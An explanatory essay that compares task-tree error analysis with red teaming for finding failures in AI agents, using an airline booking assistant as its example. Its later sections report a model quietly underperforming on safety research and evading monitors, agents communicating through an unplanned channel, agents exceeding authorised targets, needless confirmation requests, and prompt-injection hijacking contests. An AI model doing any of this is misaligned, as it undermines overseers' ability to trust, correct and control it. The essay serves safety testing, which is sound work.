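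Song and colleagues ran three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3) on five kinds of work, including airline bookings, shop orders and medical records. They marked the first subtask that failed in each of the 142 failed runs (3,656 turns in total), ignoring slips that the agent corrected itself. In the airline tasks, the weak point was judging whether the rules allowed a change. Steps 3.1 and 3.2 of the booking tree cover that judgment, so an analyst working through them would have examined the relevant part of the task.

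The agents also made simple mistakes with numbers. When one failed to average a list of times, the researchers gave the model the list alone, and it consistently got the answer right. The other material in the conversation had apparently interfered. Testing a step alone will therefore probably underestimate the failure rate used in the stop rule. The worked example stopped splitting step 4.5, the price difference, on the assumption that it fails once in 1,000 times, but the rate could be much higher in a long conversation.

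The task breakdown can also be wrong. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split web tasks into subgoals, then compared the subgoals an agent completed with the final result. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. The rest failed for reasons that no subgoal covered, or because the checking software wrongly marked a subgoal as complete. Only 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal, since agents sometimes found another valid route. A human analyst's tree could also leave out something necessary or treat a harmless shortcut as an error.

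### Which failures are common

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents divide up a task, such as writing a program. They read 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure. Their human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, which ran on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The most common failures were repeating a step (15.7%), acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) and disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%).

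Agents fail in different ways on longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up fairly well as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply past a length that varied by type of work. The study sorted failures into seven categories that draw on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). About 72.5% of the failures occurred while the agent was carrying out the task, through misread instructions, bad plans, unnoticed changes in the environment or the effects of earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% reflected the agent's design, such as limited memory, false assumptions and forgotten constraints.

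In one example of forgetting, an agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones, then much later put a "renewed" item in the basket. The instruction was still in the conversation, but the agent had stopped following it. The booking assistant could stop applying the traveller's conditions in the same way.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. Two experts labelled the same 40 traces with a kappa of 0.61, and with so few traces the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. A language model labelled the full collection and agreed with one human annotator (0.84) more than the two experts agreed with each other, perhaps only because it had learned that annotator's habits.

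These collections come from tests, where the tools generally work. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) covers 1,196 failures collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The largest group (26.3%) involved outside tools that had failed or changed, and nearly half of the failures (47.5%) had causes outside the agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may report a broken tool more readily than a bad decision, so these percentages are not failure rates. Still, an analyst who examined only the agent's own errors would miss many failures.

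The mix of failures also depends on how capable the model is. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. Amazon's Nova 1 Pro, one of the weaker models, entered the loyalty tier "gold" as a customer's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5 had largely mastered the tools but missed what a message implied. One customer wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived, and GPT-5 did not recognise this as a return.

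Several mid-range models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop did not stock it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way. The "gold" mistake is an ordinary slip in a single step, so SHERPA suits it well. As models improve, such slips should make up a smaller share of failures, and SHERPA's error modes may describe the remaining failures less well.

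### When the user goes off course

A task can also fail because the user abandons it. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues analysed 30,000 real conversations with an Alexa assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs (*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, 2026). Only 56% of users chose a task, and those who started one completed half of its steps on average. Users usually left after one or two replies in which the assistant failed to understand them.

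About 17% of interactions included uncooperative behaviour, such as unclear, off-topic or offensive requests. Such behaviour was almost absent from a comparison set of conversations by paid workers, whose messages averaged 12.8 words, compared with 2.9 for real users. A developer who tests an assistant with paid or simulated customers may therefore see very little of it.

The booking assistant's tree has a branch for a traveller who turns down an offer, but none for one who leaves without answering, perhaps with seats still on hold. SHERPA would not prompt the analyst to add one, because its modes concern what the operator does wrong. The analyst could fix this simply by also asking, at each communication step, what happens if the traveller does not answer and what happens if they answer about something else. These two questions add 12 candidates to the 103, because the tree has six communication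 steps. Not every departure is a failure, since someone who leaves a recipe halfway may have learned what they needed. People changing a flight are also probably more determined than people browsing for dinner.

### What SHERPA's modes would catch

The table below sorts the main types of failure by whether an error table would include them. "Listed" means one of SHERPA's 24 modes would prompt an analyst to consider the failure at some step. "With additions" means the analyst would need a mode from another list, a new mode or an extra branch in a plan. The percentages are the shares in the collection by Cemri and colleagues. The verdicts are judgements made for this comparison, not findings from any study. The last two rows describe incidents that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported in 2026.

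| Recorded failure | Share or source | Closest prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | A7 wrong operation on right object | Listed |
| Disobeys the task's instructions | 11.8% | A9 incomplete; S2 wrong selection | Listed |
| Skips a check or cuts it short | 8.2% | C1 omitted; C2 incomplete | Listed |
| Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | I3 communication incomplete | Listed |
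| Stops too early | 6.2% | A8 omitted | Listed |
| Withholds information from another agent | 0.8% | I1 information not communicated | Listed |
| Retrieves only part of a record | Song and colleagues | R3 retrieval incomplete | Listed |
| Picks the wrong item from correct data | Song and colleagues | S2 wrong selection | Listed |
| Repeats a step | 15.7% | "Task repeated", from HET | With additions |
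| Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Failure to end a plan, from HERA | With additions |
| Makes a check but gets the wrong answer | 9.1% | Misinterpretation, from the Energy Institute | With additions |
| Drifts to a different task | 7.4% | Wrong goal, from HERA | With additions |
| Loses the conversation history or starts again | 5.0% | New mode: loses information it had | With additions |
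| Ignores another agent's message | 1.9% | New mode: ignores information received | With additions |
| Takes on another agent's role | 1.5% | "As well as", from HAZOP | With additions |
| A tool fails or has changed | Li and colleagues | New mode: valid request fails | With additions |
| Runs out of turns or text allowance | Song and colleagues | New condition in the plan | With additions |
| User leaves or changes the subject | Ferreira and colleagues | New branch in the plan | With additions |
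| Quietly does worse on one kind of work | OpenAI | None | Not listed |
| Communicates through an unplanned channel | METR | None | Not listed |

On this sorting, SHERPA's own modes cover 47% of the multi-agent failures. Adding two modes, one for repeating a step and one for not stopping, raises the figure to 75%. Both already exist in other human-factors lists, so an analyst could add them with almost no effort.

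These figures depend heavily on how each failure is judged. If an agent acting against its own reasoning needs its own failure mode, the 47% falls to 34%. Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked whether 50 of their GitHub failures would fit the 14 types of Cemri and colleagues. They judged that 39 did not fit when they inspected the failures one by one, and that 33 did not fit when they matched the types in general terms. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

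A list drawn from one setting can miss most of the failures in another. Li and colleagues' own list has 65 types, and after they stopped revising it, it covered 68 of 69 failures from later research papers. That result is encouraging, but the 69 failures came from only 12 papers, and the list includes catch-all codes for failures whose details are unclear. The list is also slow to use. Trying all 65 types on each of the booking assistant's 22 steps would produce 1,430 candidates, which would take almost 48 hours at two minutes each.

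A developer can get a shorter list by building it from the assistant's own traces. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes software that does this and sorts the failures into those of the system, those of a particular agent's role and those of the subject matter. This method requires the assistant to fail first, whereas HTA can start before anything has gone wrong. A developer could still use one version's failures to write the error modes for the next.

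In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) ran three agent systems on 34 programming tasks and found 19 causes for the 104 failures in 204 runs. GPT-4o completed 46 of its 102 runs, fewer than the 54 completed by the smaller GPT-4o mini, partly because GPT-4o stopped to ask for confirmation it did not need. SHERPA has no error mode for an unnecessary step, so adding one would be useful. An analyst who adds a consent step to prevent unauthorised charges should also consider whether the assistant will start asking for permission unnecessarily.

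The right modes also depend on whom each agent works for. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different parties and hold private information, and points out that the same act can be loyal to one party and a failure for another. Suppose the airline's assistant knows that a traveller will pay up to $100. Leaving this out of the summary for airline staff is an error, but telling a hotel's booking agent could cost the traveller money. SHERPA's three communication modes cover missing, wrong or incomplete information, but not information that reaches someone who should not have it.

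### When one error causes many

In an example from Wang, Gooding and colleagues, an agent had to find a Pennsylvania filming location for *The Chair*. At its third step it opened the page for the wrong production, a 2007 film of the same name, and its later steps made no progress. Agents also get stuck in loops, repeating the same few actions. These loops accounted for 42% to 49% of the Gemini and Gemma models' failures in the study. The researchers trace such a failure to the step where the agent entered the loop, because the repetitions only result from it.

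Cascades like these violate the assumption of uncorrelated errors behind the variance argument for splitting up a task. They also distort any count of errors by step. Suppose the booking assistant misunderstands the request in 5% of conversations, which makes four later steps go wrong as well. Each of those four also fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. A count from the traces would show each of the four going wrong in about 6% of conversations. Treating all five steps as independent would give a failure rate of 26% for the whole task, when the true rate is 8.7%.

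The count would also hide which fix would help most. Halving the misunderstandings would cut the true failure rate to 6.3%, while halving the errors that originate in one later step would cut it only to 8.3%. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring each step's failure rate only in conversations where all the earlier steps went right.

Song and colleagues marked the first failed subtask, which prevents one mistake from counting several times but hides whatever would have gone wrong next. They redesigned the tools so that, for example, a product search also returned the products sorted by price and a reservation showed whether the rules allowed a change. The table shows how many of GPT-4.1's runs, out of 150, failed in each way before and after the redesign.

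| First failure in the run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used information from tools wrongly | 14 | 6 |
| Did not find all the information | 13 | 2 |
| Ran out of turns or text allowance | 12 | 8 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Broke a rule, or wrongly applied one | 4 | 4 |
| Lost track of its place in the system | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 32 |

The total number of failures fell by 40%, but failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11. In the medical tasks, agents that now found the full patient record sometimes ran out of text allowance, which had not happened before. The agents had previously failed too early to reach these problems. A developer who ranks steps by expected loss should therefore recalculate the ranking after each fix. The gains will probably also be smaller on new tasks. Across all three models, the success rate rose by an average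 of 11.8 percentage points on the tasks the researchers had studied and by 7.0 points on new ones.

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive error, which they define as the one whose later effects best explain the bad result. The decisive error may come after the first one. For example, an assistant might misstate a baggage fee, without consequence, and later open a stranger's booking. Bi and colleagues argue that the distinction between the first error and the decisive one matters more as agents get better at recovering from early errors.

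Finding the decisive error is difficult. GPT-5.1, the best model that Bi and colleagues tried without help, diagnosed failures correctly only 18% of the time. Their own software turns a trace into a graph of steps and checks it for ten types of failure, such as using the wrong context or stopping too soon. It found the right step in 22% to 34% of cases on one set of 58 traces from hand-built systems, and in up to 78% on simpler, automatically generated systems. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer should check a sample by hand before relying on software to match failures to steps in a tree.

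To test their software, Bi and colleagues inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. An HTA analyst could check the recovery column of a SHERPA table the same way. If the table shows that the traveller will notice a wrong booking at step 5.1, the developer can make the assistant open the wrong booking in 200 test conversations and count how often anyone notices. *MASIF* (2026) studies small errors in both successful and failed runs to see which ones the system absorbs and which spread.

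Even a careful diagnosis may not identify a single cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes often interact. A SHERPA table gives each error its own row, so the analyst would have to record such combinations separately.

### Failures that are not slips

SHERPA assumes that the operator is trying to do the task. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

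Because the tasks were matched, an analyst would draw much the same tree and error table for both, and neither the tree nor the table would show that the framing mattered. SHERPA could describe the symptoms as omitted or incomplete steps, but it would lead the analyst to the wrong remedy, such as a clearer instruction or a simpler tool. Those help an agent that makes accidental errors, but OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which a better tool would not remove.

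A motive of this kind can also affect many steps at once, including the model's checks on its own work. Even OpenAI's separate monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, so an entry such as "recovered by monitoring" would have overstated the chance of catching it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined a cybersecurity evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating. A tree of each agent's task would show no handoff between them, because the designers had not intended one. The broken-links approach would also miss this communication, because it only removes connections that are already on the map.

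A defender of HTA can reply that the method allows an analyst to list either failure. Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should, and HERA's goal errors include conflicting goals. An analyst could list the agent's possible goals alongside the developer's. For example, if training rewarded the booking assistant for short conversations, it might have a reason to skip reading the reservation back at step 7.1. The developer could test for this as OpenAI did, by running pairs of tasks that differ only in the feature that might affect the agent's behavior.

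Unplanned links are also feasible to search for, because the analyst only needs to list the places where one agent can leave something that another can read. This is easier than checking all 499,500 possible pairs among a thousand agents. In an airline's system, one such place might be the remarks field on a reservation. Text that one assistant writes there could influence another assistant weeks later, even though no plan connects the two conversations.

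The reply is correct, but it gives up much of the method's appeal. Trying every mode on every step is supposed to make the analyst rely less on imagination, but here the analyst has to imagine both the goal and the link. People find it much easier to add a failure to the list once they have seen it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was quietly underperforming on safety research, which the test was not designed to detect.

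## How prompt-based red teaming compares

An analyst working from a task tree can list only the failures that somebody has imagined. Red teamers can also find failures that nobody imagined, because one may appear while they are testing something else. But they may never test the step where the assistant is weakest, and without a task tree nobody will notice the omission.

### Who probes, and what counts as a success

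One of the first large red-teaming exercises was close to the ad hoc kind. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make Anthropic's chatbots behave badly in open-ended conversations. Workers saw a few example topics but chose their own, and wrote a line about their plan before starting. After each message, they received two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their success from 0 to 4.

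The workers made 38,961 attacks and judged about 35% of them successful. Ganguli and colleagues published the attacks and compared the chatbots. They found, for example, that those trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. They agreed only weakly with each other and with the original attackers, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

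Professional teams prepare much more. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations at Microsoft. The team starts with the harm a product could do, given its abilities and where people will use it, and works backwards to ways of causing that harm. STPA similarly starts from the losses to prevent. For each finding, the team records the system, the kind of person the tester was imitating, the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. The product's developers then design a fix.

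*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar routine with outside experts. OpenAI staff decide which risks to prioritise, who should test for them and which version of the model to test. Testers usually report in a set format that includes the conversation, the type of problem and its severity. OpenAI can turn these reports into automated tests. When the aim is to discover new risks, however, testers often receive open-ended instructions.

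Language models now do much of the prompt-based red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that converse with Astra and adapt to its answers. Astra passes this test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI also tests Astra against attacks that worked in earlier rounds.

Large numbers of people still take part in red teaming. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), analyses a public contest to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

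### The case for probing the real system

A SHERPA entry records an error that seems possible, whereas a red-team finding documents one that occurred, and the developer can read the conversation to see how it happened.

Testers also examine parts of the product that a task analyst might leave out. In one of Microsoft's red-teaming operations, a video-processing product used an outdated software component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. An HTA of how people use the product would probably not have included that component.

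Testing only known attacks can greatly understate a new model's vulnerability. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US and British red teamers then used some of the tasks to develop attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%. The model is long out of date, but an analyst who used 11% as the probability of failure in the stop rule would have underestimated the expected loss by a factor of about seven.

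Red teaming can find failures that are difficult to foresee. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, OpenAI's red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. None of SHERPA's 24 error modes would obviously lead an analyst to look for this.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) criticise red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, but in all six exercises they reviewed, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Those methods were mainly benchmarks, such as toxicity scores and question-and-answer tests, so the review doesn't show whether a task tree would have missed the same behaviour.

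Red teaming is also much better suited to modelling a hostile user, who looks for the weakest point and can keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) reports a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks, or about 3.3%, made an agent break its policy, for example by giving unauthorised access to data or carrying out illicit financial actions. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 30 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

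Red teamers can also imitate ordinary users. Microsoft's testers have played people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. They add that most safety research still assumes an attacker.

### What an exercise leaves untested

The main criticism in the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues is that red-teaming exercises often have a vague scope. Testers with little time return to harms that are easy to produce, so harder areas may go untested. Reporting is also patchy, as only three of the six exercises reviewed led to published examples of harmful behaviour and no report gave the full cost. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

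The Anthropic collection shows that the number of attacks is a poor measure of coverage. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them saved time by reusing a template and changing a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though the chatbots were trained partly on code. Anthropic staff also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the collection.

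The brief given to red teamers has a large effect on what they find. In their 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues took five real briefs and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 briefs to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for attacking a different model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the brief almost as much as the model. They conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not asked to look for. Language models carried out the attacks, so human testers may respond differently to the same briefs.

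Results also depend on who or what judges them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 did not define harm. The researchers then applied eight common scoring tools to identical responses from two old Llama models. For one model's 520 responses, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the tool, while a human judge put it at 5.0%. Two of the tools disagreed about which model was easier to attack. One of those two tools had counted many refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons.

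A task tree can reduce disagreement between testers because its goals are states that someone can check. For example, two testers who look in the airline's database should get the same answer about whether the reservation shows the flights the traveller agreed to. Judging whether the assistant pressured the traveller into accepting an offer would still be subjective.

### Giving testers defined areas

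One reply to the critics is to assign in advance what each tester will probe. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used software to generate a separate brief for each conversation. Each brief specified a rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push and a type of use, such as searching for information. Briefs on hate speech and stereotypes also named a demographic group. The 225 testers chose the exact topics and produced 8,360 conversations. Two people rated each conversation and explained their ratings, and a third arbitrated if they disagreed widely.

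Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of these conversations with samples from Anthropic's exercise and from a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. They grouped all the conversations by subject into 20 clusters. The conversations from the structured exercise were spread about as widely as the others, and 56% of them fell into three clusters on gender, race and medicine, where the briefs had directed testers. This is good evidence that detailed briefs need not narrow a search, although the comparison was not controlled because the three exercises used different testers and models.

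The researchers also included conversations that real users had flagged because the AI behaved badly. Two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and one on software and image analysis, held 44% of the users' conversations but less than 1% of the red teamers' (100 of 11,626). Part of the gap arose because the structured exercise targeted a content policy and its testers could not upload files, whereas real users may have done so. The clusters also group conversations by subject, so two conversations in the same cluster may have failed in different ways.

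Even so, this gap matters for a booking assistant because its typical failures, such as a wrong fare or a missed condition, are closer to bad advice than to hate speech. Red teamers with a conventional brief might spend little time on these failures, whereas HTA leads an analyst straight to them.

*SIRAJ* (2025) describes automated red teaming for agents that use tools. The method aims to vary the harmful outcome, the sequence of tool calls that leads to it, and whether the risk comes from the user's request or the agent's environment. Varying the tool calls is similar to following different branches of a task tree, but the method looks for risky outcomes in chosen categories, so it may miss a harmless failure to complete the task.

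### The two methods side by side

No published study appears to have applied HTA and red teaming to the same AI assistant and compared the results. The closest evidence comes from the vending-machine research, in which novices using SHERPA found about twice as many errors as those who guessed. Unlike red teamers, however, the guessing group could not test their ideas on the machine. The table below therefore combines separate evidence about each method with some judgement.

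| | HTA with an error list | Ad hoc red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Records the steps and errors an analyst considered | Records only what testers tried |
| Evidence that a failure occurs | None until someone tests the prediction | A recorded example |
| Adversaries | Analyst must add them | Testers can play them and adapt |
| Cost | Skilled work, mostly at the start | Testers' time in every round |
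| Repeatability | Different analysts may produce different trees | Developers can rerun an attack, but new testers will search differently |
| Before a system exists | Possible from a policy and a list of planned tools | Impossible without at least a prototype |

The costs are hard to compare because developers rarely publish them. Anthropic paid most of its workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, the 38,961 attacks would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000 in wages, or less than $2 each. This excludes pay for the researchers who designed the exercise and analysed the results. An analyst would need about half a day to check the booking assistant's 103 candidate failures, plus time to build the tree, and the work would produce only predictions of failures.

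Expert testers cost more, and they are taking longer to break well-protected models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse, but the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Automated attackers reduce the cost of each attempt, though someone still has to choose what the attackers look for.

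Rerunning an old attack on a new model is easy and worthwhile, but CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows that passing is weak evidence that the model resists attack. Repeating the search for failures is harder with either method, because new testers will have different ideas and a new analyst may draw a different task tree. Generated briefs like those in STAR help because another team can at least cover the same areas.

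HTA's clearest advantage is that it can be used before the assistant exists. For example, an analyst can see that it is risky to charge the card before changing the booking, and the developer can choose the safer order before writing any code. Red teamers could find the same fault later, when fixing it would mean rebuilding part of the system. They can test unfinished versions, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings may be obsolete once the developer changes the model or adds safeguards.

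### Estimating how many failures both methods missed

If two groups separately search the same assistant for failures, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many failures neither has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

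Suppose analysts find 40 real failures with a task tree, red teamers find 30, and 12 failures are on both lists. The red teamers found 12 of the analysts' 40, or 30%. If they found 30% of all failures, their own 30 must come from a total of about 100:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The groups together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, an overlap of only 12 makes the estimate imprecise, with an approximate 95% range of 65 to 130 for the total.

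The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Two things could easily upset this:

- If some failures are obvious to everybody, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The same happens if the red teamers have seen the analysts' list.
- If the analysts mostly find accidents and the red teamers mostly find attacks, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

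With HTA and red teaming, both effects are likely, and nobody can tell in advance which will be stronger. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. A small overlap between two long lists suggests the developer should keep looking for failure points.

The estimate also assumes that all 40 failures from the tree are real. If 12 of them never happen in testing, and none of those 12 was on the red teamers' list, the estimated total falls to 28 × 30 / 12 = 70. The estimate also depends on how the two lists are matched. If someone decides that three more pairs of entries describe the same failure, the overlap rises from 12 to 15 and the original estimate falls from 100 to 80.

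### What a run without failures shows

Testers who try something 20 times and see no failures may conclude that it is safe. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, they can ask how high the rate p would have to be before 20 successes in a row became unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

If 20 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 300 trials and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates these limits, giving 15% and 1%. For an airline that handles 10,000 flight changes a month, a 1% failure rate would still mean 100 failures.

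These limits apply only to conversations like those in the test. If the 300 simulated travellers all wrote clear, complete requests, the result is weak evidence of how the assistant handles real travellers who send three words at a time.

The average success rate on a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who deliberately picks the worst case and can repeat it. When CAISI tried five kinds of hijacking attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% with repeats. If every case had the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some cases must therefore have resisted nearly all the repeats, so testers need to vary their attacks as well as repeat them.

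Very good scores on single attempts can also hide the risk from repeated attacks. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attacks would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's stricter test, which requires the model to withstand every attempt, measures this risk more directly.

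### Using the tree to plan the tests

A developer can use HTA to decide what to test and red teaming to find out whether the predictions are right. Ganguli and colleagues suggested something similar when they proposed combining a list of possible attacks with free exploration. For an assistant, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Build the task tree and list the credible errors.
2. Ask a few testers who have not seen the tree or the list to probe a working version of the assistant freely.
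3. Turn each error on the list into a test, with the conditions that might cause it and a state that counts as failure.
4. Run the tests, with more trials for the errors that would cost most.
5. Compare the testers' findings with the tree and add any missing error modes, steps or branches.
6. Save every confirmed failure as a test to run again whenever the model, tools or policy changes.

To test for the error "never submits the new flights", a tester could make the booking tool time out. The assistant fails if it tells the traveller that the flights have changed while the reservation still shows the old ones.

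*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists other conditions that testers can create, including ambiguous instructions, conflicting goals, a malfunctioning agent, unreliable tools and tight deadlines. The tree helps testers decide where to apply them. If the booking system fails during the search for flights, the traveller has to wait. If the system fails after the assistant submits the new flights but before the assistant charges the card, the airline may be left with an unpaid ticket.

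The tree also helps a developer divide up a limited number of trials. Running 300 trials for each of the 103 candidate failures would take 30,900 conversations. Running 300 for each of the ten most serious and 20 for each of the other 93 would take only 4,860. The developer would then know much less about those 93, but could repeat any test that produced a failure.

The free testers are important because the planned tests miss whatever the tree leaves out. Suppose a tester agrees to an offer, then adds "actually, make it the later one" before the assistant has submitted the change. The assistant books the later flight, which costs £60 more, without asking again. The booking tree has no branch for a traveller who accepts an offer and then changes their mind. The analyst would add that branch, look for other points where a late change of mind could cause trouble, such as after the assistant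 submits the flights but before it charges the card, and plan tests for those too.

Free testers also guard against briefs that are too narrow. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, describing the target more precisely reduced the success rate for two of the three kinds of harm. For harm to people's autonomy, it fell from 19.2% with the broadest description to 15.3% with the most precise. For psychological harm, the most precise description worked best, at 22.7%. A brief that names one error at one step may therefore work well for checking a prediction but rarely turn up new failures.

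Some findings require the analyst to change the map rather than add another error mode to a step. For example, if testers discover an unplanned channel between two assistants, the analyst has to add that connection.

Nobody appears to have tested the combined procedure as a whole. A developer who tries it should record which failures came from the tree, which came from the free testers, and how many hours each group spent, so that the two can be compared directly.
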